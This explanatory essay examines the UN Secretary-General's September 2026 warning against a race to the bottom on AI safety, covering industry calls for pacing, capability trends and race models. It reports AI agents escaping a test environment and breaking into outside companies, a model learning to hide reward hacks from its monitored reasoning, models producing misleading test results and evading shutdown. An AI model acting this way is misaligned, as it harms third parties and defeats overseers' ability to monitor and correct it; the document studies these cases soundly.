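# Guterres's September 2026 warning against a "race to the bottom on AI safety"

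## What Guterres said on 16 September 2026, and what led to it

On 16 September 2026, António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, told reporters in New York that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety". A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party lowers its standards for fear of losing to others who lower theirs, leaving all of them worse off. Guterres was speaking of the countries whose companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at the time, and he asked them to agree on common "guardrails", his word for rules and practices that keep AI safe, transparent and accountable. World leaders were due at the UN six days later, and the heads of the largest American AI companies were disagreeing in public about whether to slow down.

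### The office and the occasion

The UN has 193 member states. The Secretary-General runs its staff and speaks for it publicly, but cannot make laws or give orders to governments or companies. The General Assembly, in which every state has one vote, appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for peace and security. Five countries, including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can veto the Council's decisions. Guterres, a former prime minister of Portugal, has been Secretary-General since January 2017.

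Edith Lederer of the Associated Press interviewed Guterres the day after the press conference. In *Preparing to leave office, with world beset by problems*, Lederer (2026) wrote that a secretary-general has no army, no intelligence service and not much money. Guterres told her that the post carries two powers, to speak publicly about the world's problems and to convene its governments. His warning about AI used the first. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so anything he started in September would pass to a successor within months.

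Guterres spoke to the press just before high-level week, when heads of state and government gather in New York each September. Global Issues' *UN's Guterres to world leaders* (2025) explained of the previous year's meeting that leaders use the week to present their priorities and that the Secretary-General's opening address traditionally sets the tone. The 2026 week ran from 21 to 25 September, according to the event notice *United Nations General Assembly High-level Week 2026* (2026). The Assembly's 81st session had already opened on 8 September under a new president, and Global Issues' *'This is not 1945'* (2026) reported that his priorities included AI and digital governance. By speaking before the leaders arrived, Guterres could tell them publicly what he meant to raise with them in private, and he said AI would be a major topic.

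### The days before

Warnings about AI had been coming from inside the UN and inside the companies for more than a week.

- On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned that AI could pose an "existential" risk to humanity, and spoke of "unfamiliar, even unprecedented" threats to people's rights, according to CNA's *AI could pose 'existential' risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026).
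- In the week of 7 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said that he had resigned. Cailian Press, a Chinese financial news agency, gave part of his reason in *联合国秘书长警告AI风险* (2026): people who actually build AI seriously believe that it could kill everyone before the decade is out.
- On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slowdown. The Associated Press, in AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026), described his proposal as one for leading companies and governments to slow AI's development together.
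- By 16 September Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and other industry leaders had also said that development needs to slow down.
- On 14 September President Donald Trump said that the United States already had guardrails with which to regulate AI companies and hold them to account. In the same week he called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a hoax", and efforts to limit the technology part of a "sick conspiracy".
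- On 16 September, the day Guterres spoke, Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, saying that every AI company has to ensure that its technology is safe.

Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei on the need to slow down, but did not go as far as agreeing on how to do it. Amodei wanted rivals and governments to coordinate. Zuckerberg's answer leaves no obvious place for that, because if each company answers for its own technology, none has to wait for the others. The split persisted into late November, when The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX favoured a slowdown, while the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia wanted to press ahead at full speed.

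Both sides have a commercial interest. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies train AI. The companies whose leaders asked for a slowdown compete with one another, and each would lose ground by slowing alone, so they have a business reason as well as a safety reason to prefer a slowdown that binds everyone. These interests don't make the warnings false, but Guterres was about to rely on the word of people building AI who had a stake in the outcome, and others in the same industry disagreed with them.

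Trump's remarks mattered because he governs the country where Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI are based, and any agreement among the leading AI powers would need his consent or his successor's. Cailian Press described the press conference as a break with Trump, since Guterres was asking for more regulation two days after Trump had called the existing measures sufficient. Guterres did not mention Trump in the remarks that the news agencies quoted.

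### The prepared remarks

Guterres gave nearly half of his remarks to AI, according to *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres's agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), a report by the UN's own news service, UN News, published on Global Issues. He also called for a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, de-escalation in the Middle East and an end to Israel's annexation of the West Bank, and asked all parties to the Middle East conflict to respect navigation through the straits of Hormuz and Bab al-Mandab.

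He named AI as one of the threats facing the world and called for rules on it, but he also wants countries to use it. He said AI could speed up sustainable development, improve learning, strengthen health systems and help societies withstand climate change, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres then said that a growing number of the people building AI were warning that its development "is racing ahead of our understanding of the risks". Some of them wanted a pause in some part of development, such as the training of new frontier models, and many wanted guardrails. He said the world must not ignore such concerns, especially when they came from people working directly on the technology.

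He had made a similar claim before, as his own view. Opening the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July, he said that companies and governments were deploying AI faster than anyone, "including the people building it", could keep up. He called this an experiment on whole societies, without a plan and without consent. The UN published the speech as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. In September he spoke of how little people understand the risks, rather than how fast AI was being deployed, and he attributed the point to the people building it. This made the claim harder to dismiss as a diplomat's worry, but also made it depend on how credible those builders are.

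Guterres then said that the first responsibility of any government is to protect its citizens, including from AI. National action was therefore essential, he said, but global coordination was "also indispensable" because neither AI nor its risks stop at borders. He was asking governments to regulate at home and coordinate abroad, and he did not offer a UN body as a substitute for national law.

This led to Guterres's warning that the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety. He acknowledged the "geopolitical divides" that stand in the way of coordination, and Global Issues placed the remark in the context of growing fears of an AI arms race between the United States and China. His wording leaves open whether a race to the bottom has begun, and he gave no example of a company or country that had lowered its standards to keep up with a rival.

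He was more definite about pauses, saying, "Voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied will not address the problem". UN News took "isolated" to mean that only a few countries take part, but his words would also cover one company that stops while its competitors carry on, which was the more likely case in September 2026. He did not reject slowing down as such, but added that if people believe development should slow when the risks become too great, they need "more than good intentions".

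Guterres asked first for a shared understanding of how to develop AI safely, and of when "increasingly powerful systems may require stronger safeguards" or other measures to manage the risk. He did not name any specific safeguards, such as testing before release or filters against misuse, or say how powerful a system would have to be before it needed stronger ones. For evidence, he pointed to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member body that the General Assembly set up in 2025 at his urging. The panel assesses research but does not make rules.

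He closed the subject by saying that the guardrails should create trust and aim for AI that is accountable, transparent and safe, with "human dignity at the centre". He added that countries needed to work together more than ever because the world faces three existential threats: runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality. In writing about AI risk, "existential" usually refers to human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Guterres used the word more loosely. Inequality does not directly threaten extinction, and when he repeated the list to Lederer the next day, he described inequality as a driver of instability and conflict. He ranked runaway AI among the world's gravest problems without committing himself to a view on whether it could cause human extinction, though Türk and Coxon had both spoken in something close to those terms the week before.

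The passages that the news agencies quoted contain no call for human oversight, in the sense of people keeping the power to check and overrule what an AI system does. The nearest Guterres came was the demand for accountability. Opening the Assembly's general debate six days later, he asked for stronger oversight of AI and argued that the central threat was less the technology than the lack of accountability around it (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*). That is oversight of AI companies and their systems by institutions. He spoke plainly of human control on 24 November, when he addressed the Security Council about weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports him saying that humans "must always retain control over life-and-death decisions" and that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings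 alone.

The Associated Press report in AsiaOne stated that Guterres was referring to Amodei's proposal, but it quoted no words in which he named Amodei or Anthropic, and neither UN News nor Xinhua made the connection. The inference is reasonable, because Amodei's essay was four days old and Guterres spoke of people at the front of AI development who wanted it to slow. But he spoke of "a growing number" of them, which fits Coxon, Altman and Musk as well. His criticism of isolated pauses also doesn't apply to Amodei, who had asked companies and governments to slow down together. It is safest to read Guterres as responding to the whole week's argument, in which Amodei's essay was the most concrete proposal.

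### Answers to reporters

Answering reporters' questions, Guterres acknowledged that geopolitical divides might cause problems, but he wanted the countries with "the highest capacity in the frontiers of AI" to move first by opening channels to one another, sharing information and agreeing on a few common guardrails. Otherwise, he said, the race to the bottom "could lead one day to a gigantic disaster". He named no country in the quoted answer, but the description best fits the United States and China.

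This request is more modest than the phrase "global coordination" suggests, because it starts with a few governments talking to one another and brings in the 193 members of the UN later. Guterres made the order clearer to Lederer the following day, when he called AI "a universal problem". He said that countries with a higher capacity to develop it should exchange information, set up mechanisms for transparency and have some guardrails, and then help to create "what ideally would be a multilateral mechanism" for avoiding the risks. The multilateral mechanism was an eventual goal, and the first steps toward it depended on governments over which he has no authority.

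One reporter asked whether high-level week, when leaders and ministers from every member state were already in New York, was the perfect opportunity for a summit on AI. Guterres replied that there was no time to prepare one properly. Convening is the second of his two powers, and he chose not to use it then. He said a "serious international summit" made full sense "at the right moment", and that it was essential to include governments, companies, scientists and civil society. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that a special summit on AI safety did meet on 23 November in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados.

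Guterres told the press conference that in the meantime the UN would "continue to explore practical ideas and approaches in the immediate days ahead". Cailian Press reported that diplomats were also saying the Security Council might meet on AI during high-level week. The Council had first met on the subject in 2023. Guterres told Lederer that he planned to raise peace in Ukraine and in the Middle East when he met Trump on 22 September. In her account, he did not mention AI as a topic for that meeting.

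### The argument in premises

Guterres did not set out his case as a formal argument, but his remarks and answers fit together as one:

1. The development of AI is moving faster than people's understanding of its risks.
2. Countries and companies that compete to build AI without common rules come under pressure to lower their safety standards.
3. The harm that AI can do crosses borders, so no government can fully protect its citizens by acting at home.
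4. Isolated action fails: when one party holds back and the others do not, or when nobody can check who is holding back, the danger remains.
5. Therefore the countries that lead in AI, and in time all countries, need common guardrails.

Guterres's conclusion also rests on a value judgment, that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens. Few governments would dispute that, but they can dispute nearly everything else in his argument, and the people who disagreed with him that week objected to different parts of it. Trump denied that the danger was as great as the people building AI described, and if he is right, it matters much less how well anyone understands it. Zuckerberg's position bears on the claim that isolated action fails, because if each company can make its own technology safe, their separate efforts would make the industry safe without a treaty.

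The argument also depends on some premises more than others. If competition did not lower standards, perhaps because customers and staff reward careful companies, Guterres could still argue that one careless developer anywhere could harm people everywhere. But that would be an argument for policing the least careful developers, and the leading powers would have less reason to restrain one another. If isolated pauses worked better than he allowed, a single cautious country or company could buy time for everyone, and common rules would be useful but not indispensable. The lag in understanding makes the rules urgent, because governments that knew the risks could take their time writing rules, but without that knowledge they may learn of the risks from an accident.

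If all four premises are true, common guardrails are needed, but rivals who distrust one another may still be unable to agree on any or to check that the others are keeping to them. Guterres had experienced this difficulty himself. In the same interview in which he asked the AI powers to exchange information, he told Lederer that geopolitical divides had left the UN with "no leverage" for promoting peace in Ukraine and the Middle East.

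## The claim that AI is advancing faster than its risks are understood

Guterres's first premise compares how fast AI is advancing with how fast our understanding of its risks is growing, and he did not say how to measure either. "Our understanding of the risks" could mean several things, and evidence for one may have little bearing on another.

- AI capabilities may be growing faster than methods for testing them. In that case evaluators would run out of tests that are hard enough, discover abilities only after a company had released the model, or find that models behave differently when they recognise a test.
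- Capabilities may be growing faster than methods for controlling them, meaning ways to make a system do what its developers intend and to stop it when it does not. The relevant evidence is how often systems disobey instructions or get past restrictions, and whether this becomes rarer as models improve.
- Capabilities may be growing faster than governments can respond. Here it matters how long governments take to act on a new ability, and whether they employ anyone who can assess a frontier model.

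The last of these is only partly about understanding, since a government can understand a danger and still respond slowly. Guterres's wording in September is closest to the claims about testing and control.

### The warnings from inside the companies

Guterres cited "a growing number" of people who build AI. The best evidence for that number is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reported that over 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, and Willison (2026) gave a later count of 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

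The signers asked Washington to back international work on the technology and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means making capabilities improve more slowly, without halting development. The signers wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. OpenAI endorsed the letter in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, which said that AI development may accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world will need to pace it.

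The letter therefore supports a narrower claim than Guterres's. More than a thousand people in the industry thought the industry might need a way to slow down that it does not yet have. Nobody knows how many of their colleagues read the letter and chose not to sign.

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable ones. He wrote that this was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, and that it could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

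His second reason was an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents with the same misalignment, or tendency to pursue goals their developers did not intend, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The incident shows that a leading company lost control of its own agents during a test, when it had every reason to keep them contained, but it doesn't establish his forecast. Amodei added that milder incidents had happened across the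 industry, including at Anthropic. Axios reported that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

The essay also gives a reason why understanding might lag even if everyone were diligent. Amodei thought that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive or act on their own to any significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those risks. Today's models are far more informative. If that is right, researchers can study many dangerous behaviours only once a model is capable of them, so some lag is unavoidable at any speed. But when development is fast, companies may have built several stronger models before researchers work out what was wrong with the first.

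### The Scientific Panel's findings

The Panel is a useful check on the companies because it has no product to sell. Its members assessed existing evidence in a preliminary report published on 1 July 2026. They come from every region, serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the report's contents. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

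The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) made almost the same claim as Guterres about testing and governance, writing in one section heading that AI capabilities are advancing "faster than the ability to measure or govern them". It cited a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means it grows between three and eight times in a year. The Panel also found that evaluation methods are underdeveloped, and that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Evaluators who see good behaviour in a test therefore have less reason to expect it elsewhere.

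The Panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. These findings describe the situation in mid-2026 and do not measure how fast control methods are improving, so they show a gap but not whether it is widening.

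Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before making consequential decisions, but the evidence trails AI development and may arrive too late to act on. When Guterres presented the report, his advice was "Do not wait", according to the UN's *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). That was his own conclusion, since the Panel does not prescribe policy.

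The Panel's members declared "broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point. The executive summary attaches no probabilities or graded levels of confidence to its findings, so readers can judge its confidence only from the wording. The Panel wrote that control methods *are* lacking and that criminals *have* used AI in cyberattacks, but only that the gap between capabilities and risk management *may* lead to catastrophic outcomes. Bengio said in the UN press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is a serious gap in knowledge but not an estimate of how likely the harm is.

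### How fast capabilities are growing

The pace of AI has become hard to measure because models keep outgrowing the tests. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

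Pretraining loss is a measure that does not wear out in the same way. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of text. Its loss on some text it has not seen is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p,

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1, and its loss would be 0. Log-perplexity is another name for the same quantity.

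In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, measured on unseen data from the company's own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and about 17% a year after that.

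Neither figure means that AI is now improving seven times faster. The multiple is uncertain. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish technology site Techkoll, METR put it at between four and ten, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI acknowledged that its set of unseen data was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted Ord's explanation but thought it possible.

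Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers and completed tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made this point for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Because loss can stay flat while a model becomes much more useful, the slow trend line from 2022 to 2025 understates the progress of those years.

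However, two broader indexes that combine many capability tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI, show no break in early 2026, Techkoll reported. METR's tentative explanation is that test scores also depend on how well a model uses a longer answer, which loss does not capture. There is stronger evidence for an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

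There is also a mundane explanation for the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz likewise saw little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, fits this explanation fairly well. It had kept falling before 2026, and METR found Anthropic's speed-up less clear than OpenAI's.

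Capabilities are growing quickly, and at OpenAI one important input to them has recently grown much faster. Guterres's claim compares the growth of capabilities with the growth of understanding, and the loss figures don't measure the second. They do reveal one gap in understanding, because a company may know roughly how well its next model will predict text without knowing what that model will be able to do. Developers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that Mowshowitz quoted, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists a related weakness that Pachocki himself had named, which is that loss is detached from any evaluation that a company could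 act on.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Amodei's first reason was about cause as well as speed, and it is harder to check. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic when it examined how far AI was accelerating research there. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it said the evidence could help competitors. The evaluators were free to publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but they wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain.

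Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment to mean that AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress, and that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought. He did not think runaway progress was inevitable, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow researchers down, however many AI assistants they had.

Others doubt that AI labour explains the change at all. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread open since 2024, pointed out that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were not yet good enough to help much with research, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, both companies got a one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Google's assessment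 of its own work also differs from Amodei's description of the industry. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved.

Google's and Anthropic's accounts of themselves could both be accurate. But a single explanation is hard to fit to the dates, because Anthropic's capability trend changed in late 2025, OpenAI's loss trend changed in February 2026, and Amodei dated the change to the summer. His claim that AI is the main driver is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it while the best evidence is confidential.

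### Reading a model's reasoning

The most specific evidence about how well AI's risks are understood comes from an accident at Google. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as the common problem of shortcuts, or reward hacks. A model takes a shortcut when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

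Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quoted figures from Google's safety report. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the same period, so anyone who looked only at that number would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

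That last figure is a share of the model's shortcuts, not of its tasks, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts by the end of training. The penalty made the model's reasoning look much cleaner but did little to stop the cheating. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end, for example, the unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the mentioned ones would have fallen only from about 89 to about 80.

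For comparison, Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a similar run. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and not part of training any model that Google released, so the percentages don't measure how often Gemini 4 Argon hides a shortcut. They also don't show that the model intended to deceive, since the training simply rewarded text without certain words.

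The result matters to the claim about control because reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to see why it does something, and an ordinary training mistake damaged that method while improving the visible numbers. The result is also slight evidence against the most pessimistic interpretation, because Google's researchers noticed the effect and traced its cause, and the company cited it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

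Cheng added that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turned out to be better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for that ability did not yet exist. A model with this ability could, in principle, keep a plan out of the text that its overseers read. In this case the capability came before the means of measuring it, but one case cannot show how often that happens.

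### Self-interest, and the pace of adoption

Trump called the threat a hoax, and others have also dismissed the alarm. Amodei acknowledged that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that warns of its product's frightening power is also advertising that power, and costly rules hurt smaller rivals most. Amodei himself said that one advantage of coordinated pacing was that companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

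This is a good reason to give little weight to the testimony of chief executives. It applies less to evidence that companies released against their own interests. OpenAI gained nothing obvious from disclosing that its agents had broken into other businesses, and Pachocki wrote that publishing the loss data gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Companies with the same motive to exaggerate have also published less alarming findings, as Google did about the automation of research. The Panel had no commercial stake in its conclusions on testing and control. The suspicion applies most to the claim that AI is now driving its own progress, because Anthropic makes that claim and also decides how much of the evidence outsiders may see.

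Another objection is that capabilities are growing fast, but this doesn't determine how fast the danger grows. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital or a court has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is liable before a better model makes much difference there. If they are right, governments have more time to deal with effects such as lost jobs than the loss figures suggest.

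The Scientific Panel gave some reason to doubt that adoption is slow, noting that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months and that over a billion people now use conversational AI every week. But using a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital, so chatbots can spread quickly while institutions change slowly. The argument from slow adoption is weakest on failures of control. OpenAI's agents reached other companies' systems from inside a test, before any customer had adopted the agents, so slow adoption did not protect those companies.

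## What a race to the bottom is, and whether AI safety is in one

Guterres's second premise is that competition without common rules pressures countries and companies to lower their safety standards. If so, companies may take too little care even when they know they understand the risks poorly, because they fear what a rival will do in the meantime. His phrase for this, "race to the bottom", comes from an argument about American company law.

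### Where the term comes from

An American company can register in one state and do business in all of them. It pays fees to the state where it registers, and that state's law governs how its managers must treat its shareholders. From the late nineteenth century, states competed for the fees by relaxing their rules. Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a case about a Florida tax on chain stores, that "the race was one not of diligence but of laxity." He thought the leading industrial states still believed in limiting companies' size and powers, but had dropped the limits because companies could escape them by registering elsewhere.

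New Jersey, which had attracted many of the largest companies, tightened its laws in 1913, and companies moved to Delaware. In 1974 William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote in the *Yale Law Journal* of a "race for the bottom" that Delaware was leading. He wanted Congress to set standards that no state could undercut.

Ralph Winter, a law professor at Yale, replied in 1977 that competition could just as well improve the rules. Investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers are free to cheat them, so managers who want to raise money cheaply have a reason to register the company where the law protects investors. Cary and Winter's underlying disagreement was about whether the people harmed by lax rules can see the harm and avoid it, which is also a central question about AI.

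In a race to the bottom, competition holds standards down. A useful test is whether a company would be more careful if it could be sure that its rivals would be too. An arms race, in which rivals compete to have more or better weapons, doesn't have to lower standards. Two navies can build battleships as fast as their shipyards allow and still inspect every hull, because both need seaworthy ships. Haste is also different, because a company with no competitors may still rush out a product to meet a deadline.

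### The logic of cutting corners

Suppose two AI companies each decide whether to test a new model thoroughly or cut corners and release it sooner. The numbers rank the outcomes for each company from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

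If B is careful, A does better by cutting corners (4 rather than 3), because it takes B's customers. If B cuts corners, A still does better by doing the same (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both cut corners and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The conclusion depends on how the rivals rank the outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out a similar table for rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence, but argues that it misdescribes their interests. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that the prize may be smaller than the racers think, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If a company believes that cutting corners could ruin it along with everyone else, the 4 in the table is too high, and the company may prefer to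 be careful as long as its rival is careful.

### A model of the race

The table allows only two levels of care, but *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can choose any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability c, its skill at building AI. Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

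A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader has chosen safety level s, and the follower is deciding whether to overtake.

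1. To win, the follower must set its own safety more than Δ below the leader's, so at most just under s − Δ.
2. If it wins that way, its project succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it.
3. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e. Losing is therefore worth s(1 − e).
4. Overtaking pays when s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

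The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e before the follower has a reason to overtake. It wants its own project to succeed, so it chooses exactly that level of safety, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a gap of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. At e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. The follower could then overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because winning that way is worth about 0.2 to it and letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2. At e = 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, and the risk is zero. The teams' abilities are the same in all three cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from how they feel about losing.

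Armstrong and colleagues then let capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and worked out the average risk. When μ is small, a team gains more from giving up safety than from skill, and the risk rises. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, because the top two are likely to be closer together. With μ = 1 and e = 1, their formulas give a disaster risk of 67% for two teams that know each other's capabilities and 83% for five. If each team knows only its own capability, however, extra teams can reduce the risk when μ is high, because a low-capability team is then less likely to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

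Information also raises the risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures fall to 50% for two teams and 80% for five. A team has more reason to give up some safety to stay ahead if it knows a rival is just behind. This complicates Guterres's request that the leading AI powers share information. In the model, the harm comes from information about capability, while rivals most need to know how careful the others are before they agree to be careful themselves. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledged that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

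The percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes one race with one winner, in which only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, every unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, and all teams are equally averse to losing. It leaves out customers, courts and regulators. It also assumes that safety work never improves a product, although a company that learns to make its AI follow instructions reliably has a product that is easier to sell. The direction of the effects survives these objections, since teams still have less room for safety when the race is close and they strongly dislike losing.

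*To regulate or not* (2019) replaces the single contest with a race over many rounds, in which safe developers give up some of their payoff and move more slowly than unsafe ones. In the model, only the unsafe developer bears the risk it takes, which should encourage caution. A real AI disaster could mostly harm other people.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a similar game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more money immediately, but it added to a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' appetite for risk did not fully explain their choices. Their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind also pushed them towards unsafe development, and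 those who chose it early tended to keep choosing it. Because participants were risking only their own winnings in a game, the experiment is better evidence for the psychology behind the claim than for how companies with boards and lawyers would behave.

### What makes cooperation likelier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, named five factors that would help companies escape the dilemma. Four of these factors correspond to numbers in the payoff table.

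- **High trust**: each company expects the others to be careful.
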